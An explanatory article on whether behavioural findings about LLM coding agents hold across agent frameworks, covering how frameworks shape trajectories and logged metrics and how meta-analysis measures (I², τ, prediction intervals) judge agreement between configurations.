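# Do behavioural findings about LLM agents transfer between agent frameworks?

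## What are agent frameworks and behavioural findings?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls. It can write a request to run a program, but it cannot run the program itself. An LLM agent is such a model together with software that carries out its requests, returns the results as new text and calls the model again until the task ends. That software is the agent's framework. It supplies the tools the model can call, the instructions the model is given first, the record of earlier steps included in each call, and the rule for stopping.

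Besides measuring how often agents succeed, researchers study how they behave, such as how much they test, what they do after an error, and whether they give way when a user pushes back. They usually observe a model in one framework. Other people then build on the results in a different framework, where it is not obvious that the results still hold.

### One bug, ten turns

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent, a framework for fixing bugs, and printed a
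whole run of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo inside it in their paper *SWE-agent*. They gave the model a user's bug report about requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The user reported that if a program passed the command GET as raw bytes, the library turned the bytes marker into part of the word, and the server answered "404 Not Found".

The model first searched for the file that the report mentioned and found two copies. It judged that one was left over from the build process and opened the other. SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, and the faulty line in this 671-line file was out of view, so the model searched for the function's name and jumped to line 428. On the fifth turn, it edited the code to convert bytes to ordinary text first. It then created a small script, filled it in, ran it and got status 200, the web's code for success. It deleted the script and submitted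 the patch on the tenth turn. The patch passed the task's tests.

The framework influenced much of this behaviour. The model had to search inside the file only because of the 100-line window. SWE-agent's edit command checks each change for syntax errors with a program called a linter and discards any edit that fails. SWE-agent also collapses each observation more than five steps old to a single line, and if a run costs more than $4, it submits whatever edits exist. The instructions advise the model to reproduce a bug before fixing it, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote its reproduction script only after the edit, so it never saw the script fail.

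The full record of such a run is a trajectory. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, a study of 126 pairings of model and framework, write it as a sequence of turns

T = ⟨t₁, …, t_N⟩, with tᵢ = ⟨θᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ⟩,

where θᵢ is the model's reasoning on turn i (if the framework exposes it), aᵢ is the action, and oᵢ is the environment's response. In the requests run N is 10, a₈ is the command that runs the script, and o₈ is the output with the 200 in it. The trajectory ends in an outcome, resolved or failed.

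A behaviour metric is a number that a researcher computes from trajectories or from an agent's responses, and it depends on a rule for what to count. The requests run has ten turns and no failed edits, and one of those turns executes a test. A researcher who also counts the turns that create and write the script as testing would get three in ten. Two studies that both report "share of testing" may therefore have counted different things.

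The outcome normally comes from a benchmark, and most of the evidence on transfer between frameworks uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Software engineers screened the issues for clear wording and fair tests. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and it resolves the task only if a hidden set of tests passes afterwards. (The requests bug is from a related set, SWE-bench Lite.) OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores. Its reviewers had found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory. Memorisation may be the worse problem for behavioural studies,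 because a model that remembers a fix has less reason to explore.

### Names and versions

Papers also call the framework a "scaffold" or a "harness". *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) uses "framework" and "scaffold" interchangeably, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, calls "harness" and "scaffold" near-synonyms in practice. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), describes a narrower usage in which "scaffolding" means what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) and "harness" means the code that calls the model and executes its requests. This distinction is useful for people who train models, but it makes little difference for a question about transfer, because both parts can change while the model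 stays the same.

Two other usages cause confusion. An evaluation harness gives tasks to a finished agent and grades the results, so it is not part of the agent. Programmers also often use "framework" to mean a library for building agents, such as LangChain. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish that sense from the running software around the model.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. So anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

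A study therefore observes a configuration, meaning one particular model in one particular framework, with versions and settings fixed. The version matters because a framework can change between releases. The maintainers of SWE-bench compare models by running them all in mini-SWE-agent, a framework of roughly 100 lines whose only tool is a command shell, but they caution that results from its 1.x and 2.x releases are not necessarily comparable. The older releases extract the command from the model's written reply, while the newer ones have the model make a formal tool call, and the randomness setting also differs. Large commercial frameworks also change quickly. Barbaste and colleagues examined eight systems in April 2026 and again in July, and had to substantially revise three of their earlier observations.

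### Loops and pipelines

Both SWE-agent and OpenHands let the model determine the order of work. OpenHands is a general-purpose platform whose agents can run shell commands and Python code and operate a web browser (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *OpenHands*). At each step, OpenHands gives the model the history of past actions and their results, reads the next action from the reply, executes it in an isolated container and adds the result to the history. The loop ends when the model issues a finish action, or earlier if it reaches a resource limit or an error occurs (*Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer*, 2025). Within those limits, the model determines how long the run lasts, whether it includes a test, and whether it returns to a file it has already read.

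Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, took that freedom away. Their program calls the model at set points in a set order. Given the requests bug, it would proceed roughly like this:

1. It shows the model the issue and the project's file tree and asks which files look suspicious. A text-similarity search adds further candidates.
2. It shows an outline of those files and asks which classes and functions matter, then shows the code itself and asks where the edit should go.
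3. It asks for several candidate patches, and for tests that reproduce the bug.
4. It runs those tests along with the project's existing ones, ranks the candidates and submits the top one.

The pipeline, rather than the model, determines each next step and when the run ends. Xia and colleagues argued for this design because the agents of 2024 easily went off track. A run could take 30 or 40 turns, and one wrong step could spoil everything after it. However, as *PatchPilot* (2025) points out, this kind of pipeline cannot revise its diagnosis when the candidate patches fail their checks. Pipelines were still in use in 2025, when *Nemotron-Cascade*, a project on training reasoning models, adopted a simplified version of Agentless for its software engineering tasks.

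Most frameworks fall between the two or combine parts of both. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven rely mainly on a sequential loop like SWE-agent's. The others range from fixed pipelines to tree search, in which the framework tries several approaches and scores them. Depending on the agent, the model can call between zero and 37 tools. Coding agents also differ in which part of the system does the planning, so an observation about planning in one agent may have no obvious counterpart in another.

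### Levels, comparisons and associations

Behavioural findings come in different kinds, and "it transfers" means something different for each.

The simplest kind of behavioural finding is a level, which is the value of a behaviour metric in some configuration. For example, Yang and colleagues report that with GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent, 51.7% of 2,294 trajectories contained at least one failed edit. A level transfers if the metric has about the same value in another framework. How close the values must be depends on how the finding is used. If a team sets a computing budget from an average number of turns, an error of a factor of two would make the budget unusable.

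A comparison ranks models on a metric. An example is "Model A is more sycophantic than model B", where sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A comparison transfers if the ranking holds in another framework, even if the levels change a good deal. Suppose that A gives in to a mistaken user in 30% of conversations and B in 20%, and that in a second framework the figures are 12% and 8%. The ranking has transferred although the levels have not, so somebody choosing between the two models on sycophancy alone would still choose B.

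Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two models on the same Django bug, both running in SWE-agent. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and made no syntax errors, while GPT-4 took 36 actions and made 28 syntax errors. Since the framework and task were the same, the models are the likely source of the difference. But this is one task in one framework, so we cannot tell from these two runs whether there would be a gap with a different editing tool, or how large it would be.

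An association links a behaviour to success within a configuration, such as "runs with fewer errors succeed more often". Its strength and sign together make up the behaviour-outcome effect. In Yang and colleagues' data, the runs that fixed the bug finished after a median of 12 steps, while those that did not took a mean of 21. A median and a mean are not strictly comparable, but the direction is clear enough. For this association to transfer, it must at least have the same sign in the other framework, meaning that shorter runs go with success there too. That is enough for a rule such as "treat a long run as a warning", but "stop every run at 20 steps" depends on when successful runs end, which could change between frameworks even if the sign stayed the same in all of them.

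An association can also hold in a second framework without being causal. Hard bugs may take more steps and also make the agent fail more often, in which case cutting runs short would not prevent the failures. Evidence about whether a finding transfers does not settle whether acting on it would help, and evidence that acting on it helps in one framework does not settle whether it transfers.

A finding can transfer between frameworks in one sense but not in another. For example, a model could have the same error rate in two frameworks, while its errors are associated with failure in the first and with success in the second. The error rate would have transferred even though the association reversed. If a paper reports both, each needs a separate check.

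### Findings from one framework

Most of what researchers know about agent behaviour comes from studies of one framework or a few similar ones. Among the earlier studies of coding agents that Ma and colleagues list, one examined failure patterns in about 3,900 trajectories from 18 models, all in OpenHands. Another, on repetitive cycles and missing checks, used 120 trajectories from three agents, and a third compared about 2,400 trajectories, also from three agents. This is surely partly because frameworks share no common log format. Ma and colleagues needed 45 parsers to read the trajectories of 43 frameworks.

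Studies that span several frameworks have often changed the model at the same time. Rombaut gives the example of a comparison between OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another framework, Prometheus, running DeepSeek-V3. A reader cannot tell from the data whether the model or the framework caused any difference between the two sets of trajectories.

Readers apply findings within their own frameworks. A developer learns that agents do better when they run a test after each code change, a rule that traces back to work on OpenHands, and writes it into the instructions of an agent with a quite different workflow. That developer is relying on transfer in sign. A company that picks the less sycophantic of two models from a published table, then puts it in a customer-service product with its own prompts and tools, is relying on transfer in ranking. If the table names only the models, the company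 cannot tell how much its set-up differs from the one tested. Ma and colleagues write that nobody had directly tested whether rules about coding agents hold, in sign or in size, in agents with a structurally different design.

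## How does a framework change what an agent does and what a metric records?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, describe one step of an agent's run formally:

cₜ = Context(g, o≤ₜ, μₜ)

yₜ ~ M(· | cₜ)

eₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | eₜ, aₜ)

The framework builds the context cₜ, the text the model reads, from the task g, the observations so far o≤ₜ and its stored memory μₜ. The model M then produces a proposal yₜ, with some randomness (~ means "drawn from"). The framework translates that proposal into an action aₜ, which moves the environment from state eₜ to eₜ₊₁.

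The model appears only in the second line. A framework can give the same model a different context and so get a different proposal, or turn the same proposal into a different action. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 bugs in four open-source projects and includes an example of a changed action. A model in Google's Gemini CLI wrote a message describing a code change and put some words between backticks. The model's proposal was fine, but the framework passed the message through the command shell, which treats text between backticks as a command to run. As a result, those words were missing from the message saved in the project's history.

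### Routes of influence

The available actions differ even among popular coding frameworks. mini-SWE-agent has only a shell, while Anthropic's Claude Code adds separate tools for reading, editing and writing files, and the open-source OpenCode has search tools as well. The details of a tool can also affect whether an edit succeeds. Gemini CLI's replace tool works only if the model quotes the old text exactly. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, the model kept misquoting the text slightly, rereading the file and trying again until it hit the limit. The same slip would have caused no error with a shell command that replaces a line by its number.

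But a capable model can often work around a missing tool. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its shell in another. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks.

Frameworks also differ in what they show the model. With every call, Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions (a token is a word or part of one), OpenCode about 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent about 800. When the history grows too long, Claude Code and OpenCode condense it, while mini-SWE-agent lets the run end. A bug in OpenAI's Codex left the agent's earlier edits out of the condensed history, so the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started. The framework had removed the information, though someone reading the trajectory might blame the model for forgetting it. In a safety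 study discussed later, a framework that processes its input in pieces also removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions.

A framework also affects the wording of the errors a model receives. A model in CrewAI, a library for building teams of agents, tried to ask a coworker a question but left out the coworker's name. The only response was a Python error about a "NoneType" object having no attribute "startswith". A message that the name was missing would have been much easier to act on.

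The framework also affects what happens next, even when the model mostly runs the loop. Chen and colleagues compared what happened when a model called a real tool with an argument the framework could not handle. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such bugs ended in a crash. In Gemini CLI, which often returns the error to the model for another attempt, 13 of 29 became retry loops. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 put a raw error message in the output. These counts are not failure rates, because they come from bug reports that attracted discussion, in projects whose users run different models. But they show that the same kind of mistake can produce a short trajectory with a single error in one framework and a long one with many errors in another.

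Stopping rules also differ in less visible ways. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on 445 SWE-bench tasks and found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower than Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause was a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, which happened in 52 runs. OpenCode did not, so 34 of its runs ended there, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is consistent with this explanation but not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

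Some frameworks compensate for faults in a model's output before anyone sees them. LangChain's developers loosened a parser that expected YES or NO so that it would accept "Not relevant (NO)". Gemini CLI retries automatically when the model returns an empty reply. After such a change, a count of format errors or empty replies can fall even though the model has not improved.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a fault of this kind in Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of office tasks that run over several simulated days. Sometimes the model's reasoning announced an action, but the reply contained neither a tool call nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of 400 attempts in Pi CLI and 6.75% in Codex CLI, and never in OpenCode or DeepAgents. The frameworks have different recovery policies. For example, Codex CLI retries malformed tool calls, and DeepAgents makes an extra pass at the end.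 Kimi scored about 12 out of 100 in Pi CLI and Codex CLI, against 59 in DeepAgents and 70 in OpenCode. The missing actions can't explain most of this gap, because within Pi CLI and within Codex CLI, the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

The framework and its tools also determine what the log contains. Liu and Han found that the program that converts Claude Code's logs adds extra data to every tool result and roughly doubles its size. A study that used the converted logs to measure how much output agents read would overestimate it by about a factor of two. Depending on which part of a log researchers read, they can also miss behaviour or count behaviour that didn't happen. In one Codex case, the model's text described a series of checks in the browser's developer tools, but the framework had no record of any such tool call, so the checks would appear in a count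 based on the text but not in a count of tool calls.

### Three effects on a metric

If a metric, or its link with success, differs between two frameworks, the agent may have behaved differently. Alternatively, the log may have recorded the same behaviour differently, or the same behaviour, recorded the same way, may have led to a different outcome. These explanations call for different responses and are easy to confuse.

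In an invented example, a model makes ten edits to a program, one in each place that needs changing, and three of them contain a syntax error. Framework A checks each edit and immediately rejects the faulty ones. Framework B saves every edit, so the errors appear only when the model runs the tests. For simplicity, the model makes all ten edits before correcting any, and one failed test run reveals all three errors. The error rate is the share of turns in which the environment's response contains an error, as Ma and colleagues define it.

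| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after the ten edits | 3/10 = 30% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Rest of the run | 3 corrections, 1 passing test run | 1 failing test run, 3 corrections, 1 passing test run |
| Turns in the whole run | 14 | 15 |
| Error rate over the whole run | 3/14 = 21% | 1/15 = 7% |

After ten turns the model has done exactly the same thing in both frameworks, yet the error rate is 30% in one log and zero in the other, purely because the frameworks record it differently. Over the whole run the model's behaviour also differs slightly, because it runs the tests twice in framework B. A researcher could separate the recording difference from the behavioural one by running the same syntax checker over every edit the model proposed. The checker would find 3 faulty edits out of 13 in both frameworks.

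Now suppose both frameworks stop after 13 turns and submit whatever code exists. In framework A, the model has just made its third correction, so the code is right, though untested. In framework B, the failed test run has used up a turn and one syntax error remains, so the task fails. A run without faulty edits would have succeeded in either framework. Three faulty edits therefore predict failure in framework B but not in framework A, although the model made the same mistakes in both.

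Something similar can happen with real agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench, where the agent gets the code and data of a scientific paper and has to reproduce a result. Some agents read the answer off a plot with an image-reading tool. They were right 93% of the time when they had first run the paper's code cleanly, but only 47% of the time when they had abandoned the original code and fallen back on the plot. How well reading the plot predicts success therefore depends on how often a framework leads the model to use it as a fallback. Ma and colleagues found associations that change sign between configurations (discussed in a later section).

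The error rate Ma and colleagues measure depends on how errors are worded, because they detect errors by searching the environment's responses for typical phrases in 15 categories. If a framework rewrites an error in friendlier language, the search could miss it. They treat actions more carefully, counting both a shell search and a framework's own search tool as exploration, but the framework can still affect the counts. An agent with a shell may use commands such as `cd` to move between folders, which count as navigation. An agent whose tools take full file paths doesn't need these commands, so it will show less navigation even if it opens the same files in the same order.

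### What counts as a turn?

Many behaviour metrics are counts or shares of turns, so they depend on how a turn is defined. Ma and colleagues count each model call as a turn in frameworks that run a loop. In a pipeline such as Agentless, they count each stage as one turn, even if it contains many model calls.

This affects ratios as well as totals. A mistake in one turn of a 30-turn loop gives an error rate of 3%, while the same mistake in one stage of a three-stage pipeline gives 33%. For this reason, Ma and colleagues do not compare absolute turn counts between the two designs. Comparing runs within one framework avoids most of the problem, because every run uses the same unit.

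Loops are not entirely comparable either. Liu and Han count one model call as one step, but their limit of 300 steps covers only the main conversation, not the calls made by sub-agents that the agent hands work to. It would be safer to compare total tokens or cost per model call, including sub-agents' calls, provided that the logs contain them.

### The same model in different frameworks

Researchers can test how much the framework matters by running the same model in different frameworks. Nadgir and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 CORE-Bench tasks in OpenCode and in CORE-Agent, a framework built for the benchmark. The model scored 82.1% in both, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It failed seven tasks in each framework, with only one in common.

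Claude Opus 4.6 also found its answers differently in the two frameworks. In Claude Code, it took 41% of them from the text output of the paper's unmodified code and 3% from reading a plot. In CORE-Agent, it took 21% from that text output and 31% from a plot. One task asked which group shared the most political news. In Claude Code, the model ran two scripts and calculated the group averages without drawing the plot. In CORE-Agent, it drew the plot and had an image model read it, but the image model named the wrong group. Opus noticed the mistake by checking against its own calculation and reached the right answer after 114 messages, compared with 63 in Claude Code.

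The reasoning settings also differed in these comparisons. Extended reasoning was on for Opus 4.5 in OpenCode and for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but off for both models in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues also ran each of these pairings only once, so some of the 12 disagreements may be due to chance.

Liu and Han provide the missing comparison, though on other tasks. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, changing the framework altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. Liu and Han also compared which source files the agent ended up editing, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Two runs in the same framework scored 0.80, and two runs in different frameworks scored 0.79.

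That is strong evidence that the framework doesn't cause every disagreement. The 31% disagreement on CORE-Bench is well above 13%, but reruns there might also vary more. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reduces chance variation by running every case three times and counting it as solved if at least two runs succeed. With Qwen, two frameworks still disagreed on 134 of 570 cases, or 23.5%. Of these, 75 were solved only in one framework and 59 only in the other, so the disagreements nearly cancelled out. Even a majority of three runs can flip by chance, so this rate also needs to be compared with the disagreement between reruns in the same framework.

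A model can get similar results in different frameworks through different trajectories. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, 104 in Claude Code and 88 in OpenCode. A finding about how many steps an agent takes clearly would not transfer between these frameworks, though one about which files it edits might.

The most striking difference in token use comes from *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), which tested two models in three frameworks on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose framework used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many, while their success rates were 48% and 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, the ratio was about the same and the success rates were 38% and 46%. The number of turns differed far less. Qwen took 18 turns in Goose and 22 in OpenCode.

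Some of the 40-fold gap may come from how tokens were recorded. For OpenCode, Vats and Golev added up input, output and cached tokens. For Goose, they had only the total that Goose reports. They consider the ratio sound because both figures are totals. However, Goose's figure is a little over 700 tokens per turn, which is very low for an agent that has to send its instructions and history with each call. Even mini-SWE-agent's instructions are about 800 tokens before any history. Goose's total probably leaves something out. In Liu and Han's data, which cover different frameworks and price every run's tokens from one list per model, the most expensive framework cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model. A several-fold difference is therefore well supported, but I would not rely on the figure of 40.

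Vats and Golev also sorted the failures by type and found that each framework had a typical pattern with both models. These patterns differ partly because the frameworks had different run limits. Goose and OpenHands had a limit of 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a time limit. OpenCode therefore had no "ran out of turns" failures, and its overlong runs were recorded as timeouts or hangs instead.

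Frameworks seem to change results most when a limit constrains the model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one framework, mainly to test how it handles a full context window. In the control setting, the model saw its whole history and the run stopped when the window was full. In the other, once the text filled half the window, the framework kept the four newest tool results intact and cut older ones to their beginning and end. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

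With a context window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 43 of 169 tasks in the control setting and 72 with shortening. With a window of 262,144 tokens, it solved 102 and 101, respectively. Three other models also solved more tasks with shortening in the small window. The comparison does not isolate context handling, because the setting with shortening also warned the model when it repeated itself and fixed some predictable command problems. Lewis ran each task once per setting, so chance plays some part, but it is unlikely to produce a gap of 29 tasks that disappears in the larger window.

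In the small window, the average number of turns per task roughly doubled, from about 19 to about 39. Someone who studied only the control setting might conclude that this model gives up early, when in fact many runs stopped because the window was full. They might also find that long runs tend to fail. The framework helps create that association, because in the control setting a long run is more likely to fill the window and stop before the work is done.

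## How is disagreement between frameworks measured?

If long runs are linked to failure in one framework but hardly at all in another, the difference may be real or due to chance, since each framework's result comes from a limited number of runs. To judge which, Ma and colleagues use meta-analysis, a set of methods for combining and comparing separate studies, such as trials of the same drug. They treat each configuration as one study with an effect size, which measures how strongly a behaviour is linked to success, and a standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that measurement. If the effect sizes differ by more than the standard errors can explain, the configurations disagree.

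### Effect sizes

For a metric that can take many values, such as error rate or number of turns, Ma and colleagues use the rank-biserial correlation, r. Imagine pairing every resolved run in a configuration with every failed one. Then r is the share of pairs in which the resolved run has the lower value, minus the share in which it has the higher value:

r = 1 − 2U/(n₁n₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of resolved and failed runs, and U is the number of resolved-failed pairs in which the resolved run has the higher value, with ties counting as half. Suppose three resolved runs have error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and two failed runs have 15% and 30%. The resolved run has the higher rate in only one of the six pairs (20% against 15%), so U = 1 and r = 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. r is positive when resolved runs tend to have lower values than failed runs, and negative when they tend to have higher ones.

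Only the order of the runs matters, so r does not depend on the unit. This is useful because what counts as a turn differs between a loop and a pipeline.

The standard error of r depends mainly on the number of runs. With n₁ successful runs, n₂ failed runs and no real association, it is √((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(3n₁n₂)), or about 0.05 for a configuration that resolves half of 500 tasks. Ma and colleagues accept configurations with as few as 20 runs, provided that at least five succeeded and five failed, and the standard error can then reach 0.31. An r of 0.2 could therefore easily arise by chance in 20 runs, but would hardly ever do so in 500.

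Some behaviours are either present or absent in a run, such as running a test after an edit. For these, Ma and colleagues use signed Cramér's V. If a runs with the behaviour succeed and b fail, while c runs without it succeed and d fail, then

V = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

V also lies between −1 and +1, and a positive value means runs with the behaviour succeed more often than runs without it. Suppose 60 of 100 runs include a test. If 36 of those 60 succeed and 16 of the other 40 succeed, the success rates are 60% and 40%, and V is 0.20.

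V can differ between frameworks just because the behaviour is more common in one of them. Suppose a second framework prompts the model to test, so that 95 of 100 runs include a test. The success rates are again 60% with a test (57 of 95) and 40% without (2 of 5), but V is now only 0.09. The association looks weaker in the second framework, although testing goes with the same 20-point gain in both. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviewers of medical trials, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn that a poor choice of effect measure can create such differences. V is also undefined if every run includes a test, because the formula divides by zero. Exploring before the first edit is so common that Ma and colleagues could calculate V for it in only 40 of their 126 configurations.

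### Q, I² and τ

Suppose k configurations have effects yᵢ with standard errors sᵢ. Each gets a weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², so that precise estimates count for more, and the weighted mean is M = Σwᵢyᵢ/Σwᵢ. Cochran's Q then adds up the squared distances from that mean, measured in standard errors:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − M)²

If all the configurations had the same true effect, Q would average about k − 1. A much larger Q is evidence of heterogeneity, meaning that the true effect differs between configurations. But Deeks and colleagues caution that a test based on Q often misses real differences when there are few studies and picks up unimportant ones when there are many.

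Higgins and Thompson proposed I² in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002) because they wanted a measure that depended neither on the number of studies nor on the scale of the effect:

I² = max(0, 1 − (k − 1)/Q)

I² is the share of the observed variation that sampling noise does not account for. If Q is four times its expected value, I² is 75%.

The amount of heterogeneity is a separate quantity, τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. The classic estimate is

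τ² = max(0, (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ))

τ is easy to interpret because it is in the same units as the effect. If r averages 0.35 with a τ of 0.12, the true effect in most frameworks lies roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. The formula I² = τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is a typical standard error, relates the two measures.

Ma and colleagues also report a direction split, which compares the number of configurations with a positive estimated effect to the number with a negative one. They leave out effects near zero.

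### Two rules in four frameworks

An invented example shows why one measure isn't enough. Researchers test two rules in the same four frameworks, and each correlation (r) has a standard error of 0.05. For "shorter runs succeed more often", r is +0.20, +0.30, +0.40 and +0.50. For "runs with fewer errors succeed more often", r is −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15.

The mean for run length is 0.35, so the four distances from it are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. Their squares add up to 0.05. Each weight is 1/0.05² = 400, so Q = 400 × 0.05 = 20, compared with an expected value of 3. I² is therefore 1 − 3/20 = 85%. The estimate of τ² is (20 − 3)/(1,600 − 400) = 0.0142, so τ is 0.12. The effects for error rate have a mean of zero and the same four distances from it, so Q, I² and τ are the same as for run length.

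| | Shorter runs | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Q | 20 | 20 |
| I² | 85% | 85% |
| τ | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Direction split | 4/0 | 2/2 |
| 95% prediction interval | −0.08 to +0.78 | −0.43 to +0.43 |

The rule about run length has the same sign in all four frameworks, while the rule about errors has one sign in two frameworks and the opposite sign in the other two. A developer could reasonably treat long runs as a warning in any of the four, but should not do the same with errors. I² and τ don't show this difference because they measure only the spread around the mean, not the mean itself.

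Now suppose the researchers use four times as many tasks and get the same effects. The standard error halves to 0.025, Q rises to 80 and I² rises to 96%, but τ only rises from 0.119 to 0.127. The frameworks differ about as much as before, but the measurements are more precise, so noise accounts for less of the spread.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, simulated larger and larger versions of the trials in a real meta-analysis. As the trials grew, I² climbed rapidly to nearly 100%, while the estimate of τ² stayed the same on average.

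### Misreading I²

The same I² can occur with a narrow or a wide range of effects, so it doesn't measure the amount of disagreement, although people often think it does. *Basics of meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues) gives the example of a treatment that improves a score by 50 points on average. A doctor would want to know whether the effect ranges from 40 to 60 points in different populations or from 10 to 90, and an I² of 50% is compatible with either.

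Ma and colleagues apply the usual cut-offs for I², calling a rule "universal" below 25%, "configuration-specific" at 75% or above, and "moderate" in between. The cut-offs come from Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2003), who tentatively called values of 25%, 50% and 75% low, moderate and high in *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses*. In *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, Higgins and López-López (2025) explain that those labels applied only to randomised trials, and they advise against relying on thresholds. The Cochrane Handbook uses overlapping bands instead, so an I² of 80% counts as both "substantial" and "considerable".

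For agents, the label can change with the size of the benchmark alone. If the four frameworks above, with a τ of 0.12, had only 24 runs each, half of them successful, the standard error would be about 0.24. I² would then typically be around 20%, and the rule would count as universal. With 500 runs per framework, the same rule would be configuration-specific.

I² is even less useful for a level, such as the average error rate in each framework. A level is like the prevalence of a disease, which large surveys can estimate very precisely. Higgins and López-López cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence in which the median I² was 96.9%. The median was 22% in trials with yes-or-no outcomes. With thousands of turns per framework, an I² near 100% for error rates would not be surprising even if the rates differed by only a percentage point or two.

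The value of I² also depends on how it is calculated. For 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, Higgins and López-López got values from 47% to 94% by combining different estimates of τ² and of the typical sampling error. Von Hippel (2015) calculated that I² has a substantial bias when there are few studies. Its margin of error is also wide in that case, and published meta-analyses rarely report it, according to *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* (Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and Evangelou, 2007). In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for I² runs from about 53% to 99%. The interval for τ runs from 0.05 to 0.48, so we can learn little from four frameworks about how much frameworks in general disagree.

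Deeks and colleagues separate differences in the thing studied from differences in how the studies measured it, and both raise Q. Differences in how frameworks log errors could therefore raise Q on their own, so high heterogeneity doesn't show that agents behave differently. Researchers need meta-regression to find out whether the framework or the model accounts for the differences.

### What to expect in the next framework

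A developer who reads about four frameworks usually works in a fifth. The mean effect and its confidence interval are of limited help, because they describe the average framework. In the invented example, the confidence interval for the effect of run length is 0.14 to 0.56, comfortably above zero. The prediction interval covers the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable framework is likely to lie:

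M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

SE(M) is the standard error of the mean, here 0.065, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer studies. Four frameworks give k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom and a t of 3.18, so the interval is 0.35 ± 0.43, or −0.08 to +0.78. An older version of the formula uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which raises t to 4.30 and widens the interval to −0.23 to +0.93. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, prefer k − 1, partly because the prediction interval then matches the confidence interval when the estimate of τ is zero.

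All four effects were clearly positive, but both versions of the interval include zero, mostly because there are only four frameworks. With the same mean, τ and standard errors, the interval would be 0.02 to 0.68 for six frameworks and 0.11 to 0.59 for 40.

Medical findings often have the same problem. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, looked at 479 meta-analyses that had a statistically significant average effect and some heterogeneity. In 72.4% of them, the prediction interval included the possibility of no effect, and in 20.3% it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. For example, seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps showed a clear average benefit, but IntHout and colleagues estimated a 14.7% chance that the true effect in a new trial would be zero or harmful.

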